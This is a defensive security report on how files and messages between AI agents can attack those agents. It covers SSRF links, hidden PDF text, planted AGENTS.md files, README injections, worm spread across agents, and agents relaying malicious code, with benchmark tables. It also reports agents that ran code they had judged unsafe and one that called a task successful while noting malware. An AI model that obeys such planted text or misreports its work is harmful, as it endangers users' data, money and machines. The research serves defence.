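Some of these scores probably understate the danger to agents. CVSS gives a lower score when a person has to do something first, such as open the file, and the ratings for mammoth and for Docling's HTML flaw assume this. If an agent opens files automatically, no person has to act.

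### Links to internal addresses

A link in an A2A part can lead to server-side request forgery, in which the receiver's software fetches an internal address on the sender's behalf. Many companies have internal services that answer any request from inside the network without a password. Cloud computers often have a metadata address where programs on the same machine can get temporary credentials.

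According to NVD's *CVE-2026-71428 Detail* (2026), Unstructured versions before 0.24.0 fetched any web address they received, including internal ones, and returned the response as document text. An internal page would therefore reach the model looking like part of the supplier's file. Requesting some internal addresses also triggers an action, so the fetch could do harm even if nobody read the response. OSV's *CVE-2026-71428* (2026) lists the severity as 9.3.

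Attackers can bypass a check on the link's address. A public server can redirect the request to an internal one. The attacker can also change which machine a name refers to between the check and the download, which is called DNS rebinding. Docling tried to block internal addresses, but it looked up the name once for the check and again for the download, and the two answers could differ. GitLab's list includes this flaw. The remote server may also suggest a filename for the download. Docling's core library handled such names unsafely until version 2.74.1, a flaw that OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2457* (2026) rates at 8.6.

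Developers disagree about who should prevent these requests. Microsoft offers a server that lets agents use MarkItDown through MCP, and in January 2026 the security company BlueRock found that the server would fetch any address. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* reported that on some Amazon cloud machines this was enough to obtain the machine's credentials. OX Security's *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft* reported that other programs on a developer's computer could use the same server to read private files. Microsoft told OX Security that the server was working as designed.

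That answer is reasonable when the converter's user types in the address, but much less so when another company's agent supplies it. In that case, whoever connects the converter to an agent has to restrict what the converter can fetch.

An attacker can also combine a forged request with an unsafe filename. The security company Bishop Fox describes an attack on an MCP server for Confluence, a workplace wiki. The server accepted requests from anyone on the same network without a login. Researchers used forged requests to steal credentials from a developer's machine, then used the attachment download tool to write code into a file that the computer runs whenever the developer opens a command line.

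### Scripts in artifacts

An artifact may be a web page, an SVG image or a Markdown document, all of which can carry scripts. Suppose the manufacturer's approval page displays the supplier's quote to a manager, whose review is meant as a safeguard. If the page inserts the quote without removing active content, opening it for review can trigger an attack called cross-site scripting. The manager's browser treats any script in the quote as part of the company's own site and runs it with the manager's login, so the script could read other quotes or press the approve button.

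A script can also run without a person's browser. Docling can render web pages itself, and between versions 2.82.0 and 2.91.0, a hostile page rendered this way could run scripts and contact internal services. The feature is off by default.

### A2ASecBench

In *A2ASecBench*, presented at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested both file attacks on agents that communicate over A2A. Their test system came from the A2A project's official samples. In it, a user talks to a host agent, which passes work to three remote agents. All four agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers adapted the system to travel, healthcare and finance, and used a language model to write 100 test cases per domain for most of the attacks.

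In the link attack, the attacker is the user, who asks for something ordinary, such as hotel prices, but supplies an address inside the remote agent's own network. The host forwards the request, and the remote agent fetches the address. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the client received a canary, a distinctive string they had chosen that should never leave the internal resource.

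In the script attack, a malicious remote agent targets the user. It waits until the user asks for something a browser can display, such as a page of hotel offers in Markdown, then returns the expected content with a test script and a canary added. The attack counted as successful once the artifact containing the canary reached the client.

Li and colleagues then added NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for filtering what goes into and comes out of language-model applications, between the user and the system. The ranges below cover the three domains:

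| Attack | Success without guardrails | Success with NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Link to an internal address | 100% | 23–48% |
| Script in an artifact | 100% | 91–94% |
| Flood of half-finished tasks | 100% | 85–91% |
| Endless loop between agents | 100% | 66–73% |
| Look-alike Agent Card | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Agent with hidden capabilities | 100% | Not tested |

The card test asked models to pick the genuine card from among near-copies, some of which differed by a single look-alike letter. Averaged over several models, performance was little better than random picking, which would have failed about 90% of the time. In the hidden-capability test, one remote agent returned invented results while its card advertised only harmless skills. The system never detected this, and its score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962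 to 0.749 in finance.

The result for links is fairly strong evidence, because the canary could come back only if the remote agent had fetched the internal address. But the official samples are meant to show developers how the protocol works, and a company's production system may block such addresses. A 100% success rate is to be expected when nothing checks the link, so it is weak evidence of how often attackers would beat a proper check. Both file attacks also succeeded every time in systems that the researchers built with LangGraph, an agent framework, and ANP, another agent protocol, so the weakness is not limited to A2A.

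The result for scripts is weaker. The researchers counted a success when the artifact arrived, without requiring proof that the script ran. They also placed the script inside a Markdown code block, which a correctly written viewer displays as plain text. The 100% success rate shows that the host agent passed active content along without removing it. Whether the user would have been harmed depends on the program that displayed the artifact.

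The researchers suggest that NeMo Guardrails did better against links because an internal address in a request is an obvious pattern to look for. In the script attack, the user's request is innocent. A filter on the user's side would have more trouble stopping a hostile supplier than the user in the link test, because the supplier's link reaches the purchasing agent from another agent, and the purchasing agent's software may fetch it before anything passes through the filter.

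## What can a file do to the model that reads it?

Even if the manufacturer's parser opens `quote.pdf` safely, the text it passes to the purchasing agent's model can do harm, because the model may follow an instruction in the text or treat a false statement as true.

### How file contents become instructions

Developers train language models to follow instructions, and the surrounding software labels each part of the context with a role, such as system, user or tool result. Many models also learn to prioritize system and user instructions over text that a tool returns. A file usually arrives as a tool result, so a well-trained model should treat an instruction inside it as information about the file. But this behavior is learned, and the software does not enforce it.

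The model also can't ignore every instruction in a file. A user who asks an agent to install a program according to its manual wants the agent to follow the manual. An invoice is an instruction to pay a certain account by a certain date, and paying it may be the agent's job. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write one that appears to serve it. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Trusted Executor Dilemma. An agent that distrusted all documentation would be safer, but it could not do much of the work people want from it.

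They describe the attacker's aim as choosing changes θ to a document that maximise

E_q[ 1(Agent(q, θ) = a) ]

Here *q* is the user's request, *a* is the harmful action, and 1(…) equals 1 if the agent performs that action and 0 otherwise. The expression is the share of requests for which the attack works. This attacker writes the document in advance and has to guess what users will ask. A hostile supplier's agent has an easier task, because it receives the purchasing agent's request first and can write a file to suit it.

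### What a person sees and what the model receives

A PDF page is largely a list of commands that draw characters at a given position and in a given font, size and colour. A viewer carries out these commands, while a text extractor usually collects the characters and ignores how they look.

Suppose `quote.pdf` offers 2,000 bearings at €1.40 each. The page also contains a request, in tiny white type at the foot, that any agent processing the quote attach the competing suppliers' quotes to its reply. A manager who opens the PDF sees only the offer, but the model receives the request as plain text, just like the price. If the manager approves the quote, they do so without having seen the request that the agent read.

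In 2025, journalists at the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers that contained instructions, often in white or tiny type, for AI reviewers to write favourable reviews.

White text is only one way to make the two versions differ:

| Place in the file | What a person usually sees | What the model may receive |
|---|---|---|
| White, tiny or off-page text in a PDF | Blank space | Ordinary text |
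| Invisible text layer over a scanned page | The scan | The layer's text, which need not match the scan |
| PDF font with a false character table | One set of characters | Different characters |
| Comments and tracked deletions in a Word document | Nothing, if the viewer hides them | The comments and the deleted text |
| Speaker notes in a presentation | The slides | The slides and the notes |
| Hidden sheet in a workbook | The other sheets | Every sheet |
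| Metadata and image descriptions | Nothing | Titles, keywords and descriptions of any length |

Most of these features have legitimate uses. For instance, scanning software adds an invisible text layer so that people can search a scanned contract, so a company that rejected every PDF with invisible text would reject many ordinary scans.

The extractor and its settings determine what reaches the model. One extractor may drop speaker notes, and another may put them directly after the slide's text. Extractors also lose visual information. In a PDF, strikethrough is often just a line drawn across the characters, so a cancelled price of €1.10 can reach the model looking like a current one. A "DRAFT" stamp stored as an image may not reach it. A supplier could exploit these losses with a file that hides nothing from human readers.

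Giving the model a picture of the page brings what it reads closer to what a person sees, because white text on a white page is invisible to both. But a model may read faint text that a person overlooks. Software also often shrinks large images before the model receives them, and an attacker can arrange the pixels so that words appear only in the smaller version. Some systems supply both the picture and the extracted text, so the white text still reaches the model.

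### Files that agents obey by design

Coding agents look in their working folder for an instruction file, usually called `AGENTS.md`, or `CLAUDE.md` for Anthropic's Claude Code. Developers use these files to explain a project's conventions, such as how to run its tests. The agent's software loads the file as guidance, so an agent that follows it is working as intended. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites a finding that 90.6% of code repositories configured for such agents contain instruction files.

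An instruction file such as `AGENTS.md` is dangerous when an outsider can place it where an agent works. If a supplier's agent sends a software archive containing an `AGENTS.md` file, and the receiving agent unpacks the archive into its working folder, it may give the supplier's text the same authority as its own company's guidance.

In October 2026, Forever Security reported a planted `AGENTS.md` in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but was meant to make OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, install a malicious JavaScript package. Forever's software stopped the installation.

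Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. In Forever's tests, opening Codex in that folder and giving it any task led it to change its own settings and then install the package in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would also run the attacker's command. The researchers think the length and dull tone of the 13-kilobyte file helped. Codex refused a short request to install the package.

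Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write a different attack. In their `CLAUDE.md`, they requested a small settings change and described it as connecting to the company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's requests, along with the user's login token, to a server that an attacker would control. Claude Code complied about 50% of the time, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. Because the attacks differed, the two rates are not a fair comparison of the products.

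Nobody knows how the original file reached the customer's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a browser downloaded it from a compromised website, since a website can save a file to Downloads without a click. An agent that stores incoming attachments in its working folder also lets outsiders place files there.

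Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys its instruction file is doing its job. This seems too generous to the companies, because the software could ask the user before it loads an instruction file from an unfamiliar source, or prevent the agent from changing its own settings.

A software package can also write the instruction file after it has been added to a project. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's red team, which attacks AI systems to test them, built a malicious library for the Go programming language. A developer asked Codex to change the greeting in a small program that used the library. During the build, the library ran, detected that it was in a Codex environment and wrote a new `AGENTS.md`. Codex followed the new file and added a five-minute delay to the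 program. It also inserted a code comment asking any AI model that summarised the code for a human reviewer not to mention the delay.

OpenAI replied that this adds little to the existing risk from a compromised library, which can already run its own code. The library could indeed have caused a delay by itself, but Codex wrote this one into the developer's own source code, where it would remain after the developer removed the library. Backslash Security points out that any program able to write to `AGENTS.md` can plant instructions there, including an agent with few privileges that reads untrusted files.

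Attackers also plant settings files whose instructions ordinary software carries out. Google Cloud describes a `tasks.json` file, distributed as part of a coding challenge, that was designed to download and run code when a programmer opened the folder in an editor. Security engines did not detect it for several days, and Google has linked it to a known attacker.

Instruction files may not help agents enough to justify much risk. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* cites tests in which instruction files did not significantly improve agents' success at coding tasks and raised the cost of running the model by over 20%. If these results hold more widely, an agent would lose little by ignoring any instruction file in a stranger's archive.

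### Instructions in ordinary documentation

Most agents give no special status to a README, the introductory document of a software project. But when a user asks an agent to install the project, the agent turns to the README for instructions.

Kao and colleagues measured how often an agent would follow a malicious step in a README file. Their benchmark, ReadSecBench, consists of 500 README files from public projects in five programming languages. They added a malicious step, such as uploading a private file as though for a backup, to the setup or requirements section of each file. The step was in plain view and resembled the steps around it. They tested Anthropic's computer-use agent, which could run commands and reach the internet, and counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached an outside server.

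Up to 85% of attacks succeeded against the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, so this rate does not apply to today's agents. The programming language and the position of the step within the file made little difference.

The wording of the instructions mattered more. Direct commands succeeded about 84% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*. Setup guides normally use direct commands, which may be why these raised so little suspicion. Appeals to the team or to company policy had moderate success. Suggestions did worse than commands because the agent tended to skip steps that seemed optional. The type of action also mattered, as the agent readily ran a command or used an application to send the file out but often refused to email it.

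The researchers also moved the malicious step from the README to pages one or more links away, and ran seven trials for each combination of action and distance. The agent uploaded the private file in six of seven trials when the step was in the README, in all seven when it was one or two links away, and in three of seven when it was four or five links away. Help Net Security reports a success rate of about 91% at two links across the different actions.

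Kao and colleagues think the agent grew more cautious as it followed more links, though it may just have failed to reach the last page. They recommend that agents follow no more than one level of links, but their results give this little support, since uploads succeeded as often at one level as at two.

In a simulation, four other models called a function that would have leaked data 46% to 79% of the time. These models are also old, but the result suggests that the weakness was not specific to one company's training.

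Human readers did no better. Fifteen people with technical backgrounds, mostly graduate students, each reviewed three of the altered READMEs, and none identified the malicious step. In 53.3% of the 45 reviews they flagged nothing abnormal, and in another 40% they objected only to grammar or phrasing. The researchers had asked them to improve the documents' clarity and had not mentioned security. Professionals looking for an attack might well find more, but few people check a setup guide for attacks.

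Kao and colleagues then tried automatic detectors. They used the 12 scanners in LLM Guard, a filtering toolkit from the company Protect AI, and also asked six language models whether each README was safe. Eight of the scanners detected no attacks at all. The table gives the share of files that some of the others flagged:

| Detector | Harmless README | Malicious step in the README | Malicious step behind a link |
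|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard's code scanner | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| LLM Guard's injection scanner | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The code scanner flagged commands and file paths, which nearly every setup guide contains. The researchers conclude that no detector was reliable, but GPT-4o and o3, prompted with a one-line question, did rather well on steps in the README itself. They did badly on links, perhaps because they checked the README without the linked page. All the scores are multiples of 10%, so the sample may have been small.

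The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, attacked newer models in July 2026 with an exploit it calls Friendly Fire. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* names the researchers as Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov. AI Now's *Exploit Brief* explains that they took geopy, an open-source library, and added a script that launched a malicious program. They also added the source code of a harmless program with the same name as the malicious one. The README described the script as a security checker and recommended running it before submitting changes.

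The researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to perform security testing on the library. Both agents read the README, inspected the script and the program, judged them safe and ran them. The decoy source code helped mislead the agents because the malicious program contained some of the same text. Both agents were in a mode where an AI classifier approves commands it classifies as safe, so the commands didn't need a person's approval.

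Khlaaf and Milanov developed the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files were not part of the official library, and in others Opus 4.8 recognised that the program did not match its supposed source, but both models ran the program anyway. The researchers report many successful repetitions but no success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack fails.

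The maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, had made a cruder and less successful attempt by adding an instruction for AI agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, although other agents did not. The Friendly Fire README contained nothing so suspicious, and running a security checker was a sensible step in the user's task.

### How well current models resist injection

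The best current models resist injection much better than those tested in ReadSecBench. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which searches for instructions that will divert them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to instructions in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in the company's own tests. But those tests also use GPT-Red, and a model may do better against the kind of attacker it trained with.

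An outside test was harder. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents, and it tried 1,810 of the resulting attacks on GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's safeguards switched on. It estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, now covers many more models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give several of its results, which appear here beside the earlier ones for OpenAI's models:

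| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | September 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open weights) | 64.7% | December 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open weights) | 94.3% | December 2026 |

Anthropic's models came close behind Google's in the December results. The September and December tests may have used different attacks, so small differences between their results mean little, but the gap between the closed models and these two open ones is too large to dismiss. A company that runs an open model on its own machines, perhaps to keep its documents private, could be taking on far more of this risk.

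Even 2.3% is a lot for an attacker who can send files cheaply. If the rate carried over to real companies, someone who sent 15 hostile quotes to each of 100 manufacturers would expect to succeed at

100 × 0.023 = 2.3 of them

The real figure could be lower, because competition attackers work hard. It could also be higher, because a criminal can adapt an attack to one particular agent, and a fixed set of old attacks doesn't measure that.

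Results also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. With safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded within 200 attempts. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, says the company's attacks have succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, during long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, but its tasks are closer to a purchasing agent's work than most coding tests are.

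A good score on injection tests is also less reassuring for instruction files. The tests measure whether a model ignores orders in untrusted content, but an agent is supposed to follow its `AGENTS.md`. A model could score very well and still obey an `AGENTS.md` planted by an attacker.

### False data with no instruction in it

A file can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. Suppose the manufacturer's contract sets the price of a bearing at €1.40, and `prices.xlsx` lists it at €1.45. If the agent relies on the spreadsheet, an order for 2,000 bearings costs €100 too much. An invoice might carry a thief's account number in the usual field, or a supplier's agent might return software with a report that it passed every test, although nobody ran the tests.

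A small falsehood in a file can have large consequences. If a price list includes a false note that a bearing is going out of production, a careful purchasing agent may order five years' supply.

When a file contains false information, the model that reads it performs the right task on bad data, whereas prompt injection diverts the model from its task. Even a perfect separation between instructions and data would not prevent this, just as a database protected by parameterised queries will still store a false price. Training against injection doesn't address the problem either, because false information contains no instruction for the model to resist.

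A filter that looks for instructions cannot find such a file, and no filter of any kind can tell it from an honest one by examining the file alone. Whether an invoice is honest depends partly on facts outside the file, such as who owns the account it names. The bytes can be identical whether the account belongs to the supplier or to a thief, so a filter must return the same verdict in both cases and will be wrong in one of them.

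A filter can still catch careless fakes, such as a price a hundred times too high or an account number with invalid check digits. However, checking the digits won't stop a competent thief, who will use a real account with a valid number.

Some attacks combine false data with instructions. The Friendly Fire README recommended running the script and also described it falsely. The false description was a large part of why the attack worked, because the agents were already looking for ways to test security. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes Alon Hertz, who researched a related weakness: "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them". Hertz adds that the people supervising the agents don't question the docs either.

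To detect false data, the agent needs information that the sender does not control. The purchasing agent can compare the price with the contract and the account number with the one it used last year. If the account has changed, someone can call the supplier on a number the company already had. Agreement between files is weak evidence if the attacker could write to all of them, as in the ClawSafety tests.

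Sometimes the company has no record to check a file against. If a supplier's certificate overstates the hardness of a new type of bearing, for example, the manufacturer may have to test a bearing to find the error.

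## How does a harmful file spread from one agent to the next?

Suppose the purchasing agent has read `prices.xlsx`, including the hidden sheet's sentence about new bank details, and now has to tell the finance agent about the quote. It can forward the spreadsheet or restate the contents in its own message. Either way, the finance agent receives the supplier's claim from an agent it trusts.

When a purchasing agent forwards a spreadsheet with a hidden sheet to a finance agent, the file's bytes don't change, so the finance agent can still check them against a signature or digest if the purchasing agent passes one on. But the hidden sheet is still in the file, and the finance agent's parser will extract it again.

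When the purchasing agent restates the supplier's file, it produces new text that the supplier's signature doesn't cover. The agent may leave out the hidden sentence, which would end the attack, or turn it into a plain statement that the supplier's account has changed. The finance agent cannot tell from that statement that the information came from a sheet no person would normally see. A scanner searching for the attacker's original wording may also miss the statement.

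If the finance agent passes the job on again, the original source drops further out of view:

| Exchange | What the recipient gets | Who appears to have sent it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's agent to purchasing agent | A spreadsheet with a sentence on a hidden sheet | The supplier |
| Purchasing agent to finance agent | A summary with the new account number | The purchasing agent |
| Finance agent to payment agent | A request to pay that account | The finance agent |

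The payment agent has little reason to reject the request, because it is short, ordinary and comes from an agent entitled to make it. The company might be able to trace the account number through its logs, but probably only after someone notices the missing money. Provenance labels, which a later section covers, are meant to keep the source attached to the data.

People lose track of sources in the same way. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of AI trading agents, points out that the record of where an agent's output came from is lost when someone copies it into a document that other agents read. The paper's example is the invented legal citations that lawyers have copied from chatbots into court filings.

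Wang and Saxena also distinguish infection, in which each recipient follows a malicious instruction and passes it on, from harm that spreads through agents working correctly. A finance agent that accepts the false account number and repeats it is working correctly with bad data, so a search for hijacked agents would not detect it.

### The confused deputy

The computer scientist Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988, using the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a folder that also held the billing records. A user without that permission told it to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The computer allowed this because it checked the compiler's permissions instead of the user's.

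A harmful instruction in a file can gain authority as it passes along a chain of agents. A supplier cannot change a manufacturer's records or pay itself, but its file can lead the manufacturer's purchasing agent to ask the finance agent for an approval, and the finance agent to ask the payment agent for a transfer. This can happen if each agent checks only whether the agent asking is allowed to make the request. The attacker then needs to fool only the agent that reads outside files, which may be the one with the fewest permissions.

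In a test system described in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) planted instructions in an agent that could only handle files and send messages. A second agent, which could run commands and reach the network, read the first agent's message and carried out the attacker's instructions with its own permissions.

### An attachment that the agents ran

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, measured how often relaying could turn a file into a running program. They tested systems in which an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work, gives tasks to specialists that read files, browse the web, write code or run it. The user asked to see the contents of a text file, which might be a saved email attachment. The attack then went as follows:

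1. The orchestrator asked the file-reading agent to open the file.
2. The file contained malicious code below a fake error message, which claimed that the only way to view the contents was to run the file as a program.
3. The file-reading agent returned this text as its result.
4. The orchestrator took the error for a real one and told the code-running agent to run the file.
5. The code opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the user's machine.

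Orchestrators need error reports so that they can try another method when the first fails. The attack disguises a file's contents as a report about the attempt to read the file. The agent that reads the file does nothing harmful itself, but it passes the attacker's text to the orchestrator as its own result.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, one of them with three kinds of orchestrator. They used three versions of the error message and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times, so each figure below covers 60 runs. It is the share in which the system ran the malicious code:

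| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 97% | 35% | 97% | 3% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 95% | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 87% | 68% | 77% | 0% |
| CrewAI | 68% | 48% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The averages that the paper gives for AutoGen seem to swap this test with a similar one using web pages, so the rates for individual models are the safer guide.)

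Despite its safe results in this table, MetaGPT was vulnerable when the attack began with a web page that led the system to download the harmful file. That attack succeeded in 90% of MetaGPT's runs with GPT-4o.

Models that refused a harmful request from the user often carried it out when it came from a file. When the user directly asked for a reverse shell, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never opened one. With the Magentic-One orchestrator, the same model opened one in 97% of runs after reading the attachment. Older prompt injections, which are instructions to abandon the current task, almost never worked on these systems. The fake error probably worked better because running the file looked like a step towards the user's goal.

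All four models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But the researchers also saw systems run the code after one of their agents had recognised the danger. In a CrewAI run, an agent reasoned that running the file could be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It practised on a dummy file, noticed it wasn't the file the user wanted, then went back to the original and ran it. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it.

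In several other CrewAI runs, the coding agent noticed that the code was malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but told the orchestrator that its task had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code. These cases show that one agent's refusal protects the user only if the rest of the system has to respect it. Triedman and colleagues don't report how many such cases there were, so it's unclear how common the problem is.

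Triedman and colleagues conclude that agents in these systems blindly trust one another's outputs, so a second agent may not catch what the first one missed. The manufacturer's purchasing and finance agents could fail in this way if each relies on the other to check the bank details.

### Attacks that cross companies and protocols

A2A lets a hostile agent at another company hold a conversation as well as send files. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2025). A financial assistant asked a malicious research agent for information, and the research agent sent further messages within the same session before giving its answer. Unit 42 calls this technique agent session smuggling.

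In one test, the extra messages looked like clarifying questions, and the financial assistant answered them by revealing its instructions, its tools and earlier conversation with the user. In another, it bought shares that the user had not asked for. A user who saw only the final answer would not have seen the exchange before it. Unit 42 showed that the attack is possible but did not measure how often it works. For the purchasing agent, a check on the supplier's file would not cover the other messages that the supplier's agent can send while delivering it.

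The independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin uses "protocol pivoting" to mean attacks that enter through one protocol and exploit trust in another. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) argues that the designers of MCP and A2A each planned for security as though their protocol worked alone. Syed describes four steps of an attack in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. First, an agent reads an injected instruction. It then uses an MCP tool to reach an internal service. Next, it delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which trusts it. Finally, the second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

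Mohiuddin reported related flaws to several organisations in 2026. The news site Infobae lists JPMorgan Chase, the security company Rapid7, the database company Weaviate and French government bodies, and also a Google tool that connects agents to databases. Accounts differ on who else was affected. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) names an Indonesian city, while *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, names the US federal government.

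The flaw in Google's tool scored 8 out of 10 for severity, while the flaw at Rapid7 scored 2.7. Google's tool didn't properly check where redirects led, so it followed them to internal addresses. Google fixed the flaw by restricting the addresses the tool could contact.

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects in the iXBT article that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. A French article, *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, also classifies it as prompt injection. According to the French article, the malicious text enters through a helper agent, such as a translator, which often has weak filters or none. The next agent obeys the text because it trusts the sender.

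Vervier seems right about how the attack starts. The flaws the organisations fixed were also familiar, since Stanciuc describes them as server-side request forgery. The fixes therefore confirm one step of the attack, but they are weaker evidence that a complete attack across several protocols would work. The new name still helps show where checks are missing. Infobae explains that each agent in the chain may be doing what its designers intended, so a company that monitors each one separately may see nothing unusual.

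### Files that agents reread

A relayed instruction usually disappears when the conversation ends, but it can last much longer if an agent copies it into a file that its software later reloads. Many long-running agents keep such files, including instruction files like `AGENTS.md`, memory notes, and lists of scheduled tasks.

Zha and Wang describe the danger as a sequence of three events:

W(f, t₁) → R(f, t₂) → A(t₃), where t₁ < t₂ < t₃

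An agent first saves attacker-influenced text to a file. The software later loads that file into a model's context, and the model then takes a risky action, such as running a command or messaging another agent. Days may pass between saving the file and loading it, so a filter that examines one conversation at a time can miss the connection.

A source-code analysis of three open-source agent frameworks found 31 files or other stores that could serve as *f*. The tests targeted the task list that an agent rereads on a schedule to check for work. After one hostile message, the agent wrote the attacker's text into its task list. At the next scheduled reading, it posted the text in a shared channel, where another agent read it and did the same.

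Zha and Wang report that infection spread along chains of three agents in each framework, and along one chain that crossed between frameworks, with no human action after the first message. An agent that could not send messages stayed infected but did not infect others. One that could not write files still passed the text on, but did not keep it. Zha and Wang do not name the frameworks while the frameworks' developers work on fixes. They tested only two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and do not give the number of trials. The study shows that such chains can form, but the reported 100% compliance for both models is hard to interpret.

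Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide much better measurements in *AgentWorm*. They built a worm (an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next) for the personal agent OpenClaw. An infected agent persuades another to add a block of text to its `AGENTS.md`. The block contains instructions to perform a harmful task every time the agent starts and to pass the whole block on to other agents.

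The researchers tried three ways of delivering the text: a link to a web page, a skill package from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and a direct message. They combined these with three harmful tasks and five models, and ran each combination 50 times:

3 × 3 × 5 × 50 = 2,250 trials

In each trial, the infected agent had up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns. The trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the text, performed the harmful task after a restart and then passed the text on during ordinary conversation. Overall, 63% succeeded:

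| Model | Saved the text | Performed the task | Passed the text on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Kimi-K2.5 passed the text on more often than it performed the harmful task. Some agents therefore spread the text without performing the task themselves, and a company that watches only for harmful commands would miss them.

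Skill packages were the most effective route, with a success rate of 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web links. In a further 90 trials, no agent removed the text from `AGENTS.md` on its own, and it was still there after five restarts every time.

Zhang and colleagues started 90 longer chains and followed each for up to five hops. The chance of success at each further hop was 96% for skill packages, 86% for web links and 74% for direct messages. The first two routes deliver the same file every time, whereas an agent that sends a direct message has to write the text out again. In direct messages the wording drifted, so that an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer. This rewording slowed the attack, but an attacker can prepare for it. Zha and Wang report that text optimised to survive summaries and paraphrases kept more of its effect.

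These experiments used the real OpenClaw software, but every agent ran on the same computer, and a program relayed messages in place of real chat services. The researchers infected the first agent themselves and installed the skill packages in advance. No people were present who might have noticed an agent asking others to edit their settings. Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly.

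None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose current models resist prompt injection much better than most open ones. But the weakness extends beyond OpenClaw. An adapted version of the worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, with Minimax-M2.5 as the model.

An image can also carry an infection. Wang and Saxena describe Agent Smith, an earlier experiment that simulated up to one million agents. The researchers placed one manipulated image in a single agent's memory, and its effect spread to almost all the others through conversations between pairs of agents.

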